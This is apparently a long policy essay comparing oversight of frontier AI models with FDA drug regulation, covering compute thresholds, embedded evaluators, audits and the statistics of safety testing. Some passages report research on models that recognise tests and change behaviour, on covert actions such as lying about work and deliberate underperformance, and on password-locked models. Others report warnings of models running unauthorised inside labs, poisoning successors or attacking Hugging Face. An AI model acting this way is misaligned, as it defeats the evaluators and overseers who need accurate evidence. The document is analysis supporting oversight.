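A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. Meta disclosed both figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

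6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

which matches the number that Meta published itself. The three main laws with such thresholds would treat this model differently.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue condition | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | None | A presumption of "systemic risk"; notice to the European Commission within two weeks; duties to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
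| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Extra duties above $500 million a year | A public report when the model is released and incident reports within 15 days; larger developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Over 10²⁶ | Above $500 million a year | Registration of the developer, a published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |

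Llama 3.1 is over the European threshold and well under the American ones. None of these laws lets an official forbid a model because of how much computation was used to train it. Only the European law requires a notice about a particular model, which the developer must give within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers book their computing power in advance, the two weeks should usually start before training ends.

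A regulator could also use the operation count to estimate how many chips a run needs. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieved in training Llama 3.1, a run of 10²⁶ operations lasting 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. With a registry, the regulator could list every owner with that many chips and ask about those that had sent no notice. The registry would have to be very accurate. If it covered three million chips and 1% were unaccounted for, those would be enough for such a run. The smuggled chips in the estimate above could finish it in less than a week if they were all this fast and in one place.

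### What the count leaves out

The FDA doesn't judge a drug's safety by the tonnage of its active ingredient, and training compute is similarly limited as a measure of an AI model's safety. Among models built at about the same time with similar methods, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But compute doesn't show whether a model refuses to help a criminal, or whether its developer has protected the weights from theft. Removing a model's safeguards through further training takes very little compute, so the harmless and dangerous versions can have nearly the same total.

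Training compute is also not a dependable guide to ability. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results close to those of the leading closed models. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1.

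This gap will probably widen, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability needs. *Certified Safe* described algorithms as improving about as fast as training compute was growing. If the training compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ about two years later. Training runs that produced it would have fallen below the thresholds in California and New York long before that.

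At the same time, the largest runs keep growing. *Certified Safe* put the growth at more than fourfold a year, and noted that in mid-2024 no model had yet reached the 10²⁶ operations at which President Biden's order required reports. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more models that are no longer remarkable and misses more and more that are capable. The usual answer is to update the threshold, which the laws allow. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new statute, and a California agency must recommend revisions every year. But no single number fixes both problems, because a higher one misses more small models that are capable and a lower one catches more ordinary models.

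Combining compute with other criteria works better than using compute alone. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small model of this kind might do unusual harm. The American revenue conditions spare small companies, though a small company can also build a dangerous model.

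These errors matter less if crossing the threshold only requires a developer to notify the regulator. An unnecessary notice means some extra paperwork, and a missed one leaves the regulator no worse informed than it is now. If the same threshold decided whether a model could be released, errors would be far more serious, and developers would have a strong reason to stay just under it. Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing which developers to ask for information, but a poor one for deciding which models to allow.

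### Compute after training, and compute elsewhere

Developers increasingly improve a model after its main training. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, had raised the V3 base model's score on a hard school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The company later said that training its full reasoning model, R1, took about a twentieth of the computing time V3 had taken. California's definition counts this later training, so a developer can't avoid it by giving part of the training another name. But the later training adds only about a twentieth to the count, so the count barely reflects an improvement of that size.

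Compute used to run a model after training doesn't count. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a team of AI agents running on a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 wrote ten billion tokens in pursuit of one goal, that would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a four-thousandth of the compute used to train the model. The team could still achieve things that a single short answer never would. A training notice can't cover this use, although a cloud provider that knows its customers might spot the heaviest users.

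Splitting a training run between sites can help a developer hide it, even though the laws count all of the run's operations wherever they happen. If a customer divides a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five cloud companies, each sees only 2 × 10²⁵, and none would report it under a rule that started at 10²⁶. To detect this, providers would have to report at a much lower level, and someone would have to work out that five customers with different names were the same one and add their reports together. Drug tracing data is also spread across many companies, but the serial number on each box links the records, whereas a training run has no serial number unless the developer gives it one.

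Inspecting foreign data centres raises the same problem the FDA had in China, where its inspectors needed the consent of a government with other priorities. The European law avoids part of this problem by applying to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. American export rules can also attach conditions to chips in other countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, and that people will get round any single point of control. This objection applies more strongly to using chips to deny others AI than to using them to find out who is building it, because even a partial register narrows the search.

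A threshold or a duty of notice will have little effect, though, on a developer that sells nothing in Europe and trains on smuggled chips in a country that shares no records. The FDA could stop suspect heparin at the border, but a finished model can cross a border as an ordinary file transfer, unseen by customs officers.

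## Oversight during training and internal use

Once a regulator knows that a large training run is under way, it needs powers it can use before the model is finished. The FDA has several such powers over medical products. It discusses test plans with companies, decides whether they may try a drug on people, stops trials that become too dangerous, and inspects factories. Most of the AI equivalents are voluntary, and the most ambitious are new. Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI has agreed to admit others.

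### Test plans and the power to stop

Companies often meet with the FDA before they apply to test a drug in people, to ask which animal studies the agency will expect. For a large later trial, a company can submit the whole plan for review, and the agency has 45 days to respond. If they agree in writing that the design is adequate, the FDA can't withdraw its agreement after the trial begins unless it finds a substantial scientific problem.

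A developer and a regulator could make a similar agreement before a training run. They would specify which abilities to test for, when in the run to test for them, and which results would make the developer stop. The developer then couldn't swap a test for an easier one after seeing the scores. But nobody can list in advance everything a new model might learn to do, so evaluators also need the freedom to investigate unexpected behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has some of this freedom under its agreement with OpenAI. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it goes.

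Even after the FDA has allowed a trial to start, it can stop the trial at any time with a clinical hold if volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. In the second case, the agency doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous, and the trial waits until the company supplies the missing information. This would be a valuable rule for AI, because a regulator may never be able to prove in advance that a model is dangerous. The California and New York laws on frontier models have no similar rule.

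### Records and inspections

A factory can test only a few finished tablets from each batch, so testing can't find every bad one. Regulators therefore also control how companies make their products. A device manufacturer must have a quality management system, with written procedures and records for design, production, testing and correction. The manufacturer records what users need, turns this into specifications, checks the design against them, and tests whether the product works for the people who will use it. Someone with authority has to approve each later change. If a pump fails, the company must look for the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked.

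FDA inspectors may enter a factory at any reasonable time, read these records and take samples. If the company refuses, the law treats its products as adulterated, and it can't sell them. Before February 2026, inspectors couldn't routinely see a device maker's internal audits, because the FDA wanted companies to write those frankly. A rule that took effect that month lets inspectors see them. An AI regulator would face the same choice about developers' internal risk assessments.

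For a model, the records would show where the training data came from, what the developer filtered out, which behaviour it rewarded, what went wrong during the run and who decided to carry on. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended compulsory documentation of models and datasets from the first stage of training, including an assessment of abilities and risks. In their safety frameworks, developers set out the dangers they will test for and the safeguards they will apply. These frameworks are rather like the manual of a quality system, which is of little use unless someone checks whether the company followed it.

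METR has done some of this work at Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR then updated its review to cover Anthropic's planned changes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next report, from August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could only publish its disagreement, whereas if a medical device had passed an internal limit, the manufacturer would have to investigate and an FDA inspector could ask to see the file.

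Practical tests of a company's controls also find problems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. A second METR employee did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR says both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

### A model can do harm before release

Carpenter and Ezell raised the risk that an unreleased model could be stolen. Unlike an unapproved drug in a locked cupboard, such a model can also do harm through use, because developers now use their newest models internally before release, as agents that write code and help with research.

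Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could start running without authorisation inside the company developing it, or try to poison its successor. A poisoned successor would be especially hard for a regulator to deal with, because it would already have the flaw when its own tests began. Apollo also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

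Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The story relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but Anthropic's response that keeping a model internal does not make it safe supports part of it.

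Internal use also weakens a veto over release. In the invented example used earlier to explain the veto, a company that earned nothing without approval would pay up to 57.2 for a test that gave it a 58% chance of approval. Suppose the product is a model that would still be worth 30 to the company if it never left the building. With the test, the company can now expect

57.2 + (0.42 × 30) = 69.8

because it can still use a model that fails. Without the test it gets 30, so it will pay only 39.8. If private use were worth as much as release, it would pay nothing. A gate at release alone would thus give developers a reason to keep their best models to themselves, and the regulator would never examine the ones that most worry their own staff.

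### Rules for trials fit better than rules for sale

A regulator can permit a trial if it decides the next step is acceptable given earlier test results, whereas approval for sale requires it to judge that a product's benefits outweigh its risks in a named use. The trial standard suits an unfinished AI model, which has no labeled use and no customers. In a trial, the regulator also limits the dose and the number of people. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer use a new model for ordinary programming under close monitoring, but not yet for training its successor, or allow a hundred copies before allowing a hundred thousand.

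The limits on a trial matter as much as the permission to run it. In 2006, British regulators allowed the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at 500 times the human dose. Doctors gave it to six volunteers about ten minutes apart, and all six suffered organ failure, though they survived. If the doctors had waited a day after the first volunteer, only one man would have been hurt. European guidance now recommends a gap between dosing the first volunteer and the next.

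Some features of drug trials do not carry over to AI. Trial volunteers consent to the risk, whereas Hugging Face had not. Raising a dose slowly works because a drug that is dangerous at a high dose usually shows some sign of danger at a lower one, but a model that can detect that it is being tested may show no such sign. And when the FDA stops a trial, the volunteers stop taking the drug, but a halted model stays on the company's servers, where someone could still steal it. A hold on a model would therefore have to include rules for securing the weights.

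In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed something close to a trial rule. He called for a law that would require risk assessments, provide for outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

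A waiting period does little unless someone uses the time and can block the model at the end. If the proposal included that power, it would resemble the FDA's 30 days to object to a human trial. But the FDA spends those days reading studies that the company has already finished, whereas AI evaluators would have to do much of their testing during the wait, because a new model isn't in its final form until training ends. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be roughly long enough for one investigation of that size, but 14 days would be too short.

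A wait also delays the next model by less than its own length, because the older model carries on working. If the new model does research *s* times as fast as the old one, then a wait of *w* days delays the successor by roughly

w × (1 − 1/s)

days, ignoring other bottlenecks. For a model that is twice as fast, a 14-day wait costs the developer 7 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days costs it 30 to 45.

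The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes six more generations of models might follow once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total between a year and a year and a half. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the plan as a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

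A strict trial rule might still lead to an open-ended wait. If nobody could show after 90 days that a model was safe to use for work on its successor, a regulator following the FDA's practice on clinical holds would keep the wait in place. Amodei's plan needs to cover that case.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR staff access much like an employee's. Six of them have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic encourages its own staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic doesn't pay METR. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR also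 refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The nonprofit laboratory has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people with four months to find out whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Goodfire, which studies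 the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

| Inspector | Who chooses | What they see | Who can edit or delay the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA inspector in a factory | The FDA | Premises, equipment, samples and most records | The FDA, which removes trade secrets before publishing |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto publication |
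| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what its staff said unless Apollo can establish it independently |

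OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction in the table, because no release gate would cover those models. Transluce will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see results only for released models.

The first serious test of Anthropic's terms came on November 5, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In October the company had said it could redact only narrow categories set in advance,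 such as customer data and details of model architecture, but for this assessment it could remove anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide it, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore has to trust METR's account. FDA inspectors also see trade secrets, which the agency keeps from the public, but the agency has the evidence and decides what to remove, so a public body can check the reasoning.

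*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. It also questioned METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. METR has published findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some evidence of its independence, but the objection about authority is right. Embedded evaluators are more like the data monitoring committees of large drug trials than like FDA inspectors. These committees are made up of outside experts whom the company appoints to review confidential results during the trial. They can recommend stopping the trial, but the company decides. This works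 in medicine partly because the FDA can also stop the trial and will examine the results afterwards.

### Audits by law and by agreement

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Developers will presumably choose and pay their auditors, as listed companies do, and the audits' value will depend largely on what developers have to show the auditors and whether they can edit the results. But developers won't be able to cancel the audits when the findings become awkward.

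Yearly audits are slow for this stage of development. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic's models made as much progress in the past year as they would have made in about two years at the earlier pace. A developer could train a model, use it to help develop its successor and retire it between audits. Annual audits are therefore better suited to checking whether a company keeps proper records and follows its own procedures than to deciding whether it may use a particular model.

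The federal deadlines come sooner. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and their deadline for doing so is a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due, on January 31, 2027.

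The accord may leave the terms of access and editing to each contract. OpenAI presents its November pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If the pilot does fulfill them, a company can meet the December deadline with an auditor who sees only what the company agrees to show.

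## What counts as evidence of safety

Even an auditor with full access to an AI company must decide which results would show that a model is safe. Drug regulators have had decades to work this out for drugs, and they know what a convincing trial looks like and roughly what it can miss. AI researchers have borrowed some of their methods, including randomised trials, but the statistics depend on conditions that general-purpose models often don't meet.

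### What makes a drug trial informative

Most people's pain fades in the days after an operation, whatever they take. If Vertex had simply given Journavx to surgical patients and asked how they felt, the drug would have seemed to work even if it did nothing. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), a trial is meant to separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

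A control group makes it possible to tell whether a drug works. Patients on a placebo also heal with time, so a difference between the groups suggests that the drug had an effect. Random assignment stops the healthier patients from ending up in one group, and keeping the assignment secret stops patients' and doctors' hopes from influencing the results. A company can do without a simultaneous control group only in special cases, such as when a disease reliably kills or when the drug is a general anaesthetic, whose effect is obvious.

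The researchers must also make sure the participants have the disease, because the result applies only to people like them who take the drug in the same way. The company must state its objectives and methods of analysis in the trial plan. If it measured 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug and tested each at the usual 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result.

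The FDA is now ready to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, so the details of that evidence matter more. Under the agency's 2026 draft guidance, the strength of the evidence depends on the trial's design, conduct and analysis, how persuasive the results are, and what the rest of the development programme showed.

### Surrogate endpoints

Cancer patients mostly want to live longer, but measuring survival can take years. Companies therefore often measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, or how long it stops them from growing. An outcome measured in place of the one that matters is called a surrogate endpoint. It is useful if drugs that improve it reliably improve the real outcome too, but a drug can improve the surrogate without doing so. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it had delayed tumour growth by more than five months in a trial. Later trials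 found a shorter delay and no gain in survival, and the agency withdrew its approval for that use in 2011.

A drug can also improve a surrogate measure while increasing deaths. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. Two of these drugs did suppress irregular beats, but when researchers compared them with placebos, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebos.

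FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) suggests that a company may need safety data from more patients if it has shown a benefit only on a surrogate endpoint, because the size of the real benefit is then uncertain.

Most evidence about AI models comes from surrogate measures, usually sets of questions with known answers. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such scores can mislead. Working alone on ten written medical scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using whatever source they liked. The models had the knowledge, but users failed to benefit from it because they didn't know what to mention or which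 suggestion to believe.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in a fraction *p* of patients. The probability that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing no reactions, at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has the reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so a million later patients could suffer a thousand cases.

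For a drug taken long-term for a non-life-threatening condition, the FDA generally recommends giving it to 1,500 people before approval. If none of them has a particular reaction, its true rate is probably below 1 in 500. But only 100 of them need to take the drug for a year, so a reaction that appears only after many months could affect 3% of patients and go unseen. The FDA accepts that no pre-approval database can be large enough to catch everything, and relies on reports from patients and doctors after approval.

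The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If 100,000 test conversations produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. A popular chatbot can have a billion conversations, and at that rate 30,000 of them would produce dangerous answers. To lower that limit to one in a billion, testers would need three billion conversations with no dangerous answers.

Even this modest guarantee requires the test conversations to be independent and typical of real use. If testers write 1,000 questions and have a computer rephrase each one a hundred times, they get 100,000 questions, but the rephrased versions will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the effective sample is only 1,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. If testers find a failure and the developer trains it away, the old results no longer apply because the model has changed,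 and the testers need fresh conversations.

The rule does not apply to attackers, because they do not choose their inputs at random. Suppose an odd phrasing gets past a model's safeguards every time but appears in only one ordinary conversation in a million. Testers would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it in 100,000 conversations. An attacker who found it could use it every day and publish it, and the failure rate for anyone using it would be 100%. Persistence also helps attackers. If random attempts succeed at a rate of 3 in 100,000, which the clean test could not rule out, someone who automates 100,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

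Computer security is a closer comparison than medicine here, because people may read an AI system's test results and search for a way around them. Bacteria may evolve resistance to a drug, but no drug has to withstand this kind of deliberate search.

### Models that recognise a test

For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, because the cars would have passed every time. Researchers exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

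A developer could do something similar on purpose. *Certified Safe* describes "password-locked" models, which imitate a less capable model until someone enters a password. A model may also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. This was mainly a concern when Carpenter and Ezell cited it in 2024, but researchers have since shown that models can often distinguish tests from real use.

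In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

A second experiment that year, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, showed that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as lying about its work or underperforming on purpose, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they weakened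 it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests rather than better conduct. Newer, more capable models are presumably better at recognising tests too.

Test conversations that the model recognizes as tests don't count toward the useful sample. If the model mistakes only one test conversation in a hundred for real use, then 100,000 clean conversations include only 1,000 that are evidence about real use, and the limit goes back up to 3 in 1,000. In practice nobody knows the proportion. Testers can replay real conversations or look inside the model for signs that it has noticed the test. They can also compare its test results with its behavior in monitored use, roughly as the researchers did with the diesel cars. None of these methods gives a new confidence limit.

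### A trial of a product and a trial of a hazard

AI can meet the medical standard of evidence when it has a specific task. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this with using AI to assign each examination to one or two radiologists and to help them spot cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women were screened with AI and 52,872 without it.

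The researchers had chosen the rate of interval cancers as their primary endpoint in advance. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screenings, which can mean that the last screening missed something. The researchers had also decided that AI would count as no worse if they could rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than without it. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI narrowly met the standard, since the upper end of that range was just below the limit of 1.20. The trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, because a ratio of 1, meaning no difference, is well inside the range. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without, and false alarms were equally common.

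A health service could fairly use this result to adopt the same software for the same job, but not to do without radiologists or buy a rival program. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0, and even a later version would need some argument that it is similar enough. Interval cancers are also a surrogate measure, since screening aims to prevent deaths from breast cancer, which the trial did not measure.

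The other trial concerned a danger of general-purpose models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on harmless stand-in tasks without instruction. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

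The primary endpoint was finishing all three core tasks, which four people with AI and five people without it did. In one of the tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

| | Mammography trial | Biology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One version of one program | Every leading model from three developers, with new ones added as they came out |
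| Participants | 105,915 women | 153 novices |
| Comparison | Two radiologists without AI | The internet without AI |
| Primary endpoint | Cancers diagnosed between screenings | Finishing three laboratory tasks |
| Result with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 | 5.2% and 6.6% |
| Ratio and 95% interval | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Largest acceptable ratio, fixed in advance | 1.20 | None |

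Neither trial found a significant difference in its primary endpoint, but only the Swedish one can support a claim that AI is no worse, because Gommers and colleagues designed it to rule out harm above a limit. Hong and colleagues were trying to detect an increase in success, and their interval includes the possibility that AI made success more than two and a half times as likely. They had planned for success rates of 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. According to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

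A regulator that wanted proof of safety would have to set a limit, as the Swedish researchers did. If AI really makes no difference, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 2 × (1 − p)/p × (2.8 / ln M)²

where *p* is the success rate without AI, *M* is the largest ratio the regulator will tolerate, and 2.8 corresponds to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing. With *p* at 6.6%, ruling out a doubling takes about 460 people in each group, six times as many as took part. Ruling out a 20% increase, the Swedish margin, takes about 6,700 in each. Easier tasks would bring the numbers down, but they would also be less like the real thing.

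The choice of endpoint matters as much as the numbers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. Someone who saw only this study would conclude that AI had removed most of the barrier, while the laboratory trial alone might suggest that it had removed none. The laboratory trial is closer to the outcome that matters, but it too left out steps, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

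### How fast the result ages

A hospital can keep using version 1.7.0 of its screening software for as long as the maker supports it, but the models in the biology trial were going out of date before the trial ended. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the trial, and METR (2026), in a post on the trial's lessons, counts four new frontier models released during the study. The results came out the following February.

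By November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans had reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. One task required choosing the right pieces of DNA before any work at the bench. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the correct pieces and 12 went on to succeed, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29, or 41%, succeeded, about twice the rate that the original figures implied. The models had given a lot of bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

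So the trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about those on sale now. It is still somewhat useful as a baseline because it showed how few novices succeed with the internet alone. Experts had disagreed about that number and mostly overestimated it.

METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each model can be trusted. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but it took four people more than a year. Developers often leave only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR considers it tolerable to release first and run the trial later only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards, which it can't do for an open-weight model.

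### Capability tests and red-teaming

For most releases, the evidence has to come from faster methods. In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators check whether a model can do a harmful task, usually with its safeguards off. In red-teaming, they try to get past the safeguards.

Capability tests used to be reassuring, because a model that couldn't answer exam questions about viruses was unlikely to be much help in making one. The tests stopped being able to rule out that danger in early 2025, when, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, as the laboratory trial showed.

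A low score is evidence of safety only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices working with the same models, so a test with unskilled users can understate what a model can do. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. Scores can also overstate a model's ability when it has seen the questions during training.

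A single successful red-team attack proves that a model has a flaw, but failed attacks prove little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. A report that a model was red-teamed "extensively" is too vague to compare with other tests. Fixing an endpoint beforehand, as in a drug trial, would help. A developer and a regulator might agree, for instance, that a model passes if five experienced testers with full access can't get a complete answer to any of ten forbidden questions in 200 hours of work. The result would cover only that much effort, and criminals may have more people and time, but another team could repeat the test and a later model could be held to the same standard.

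### Releasing a model in stages

Drug trials move from a few dozen people to a few thousand, and a developer can similarly widen access to a model step by step. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it watched for misuse.

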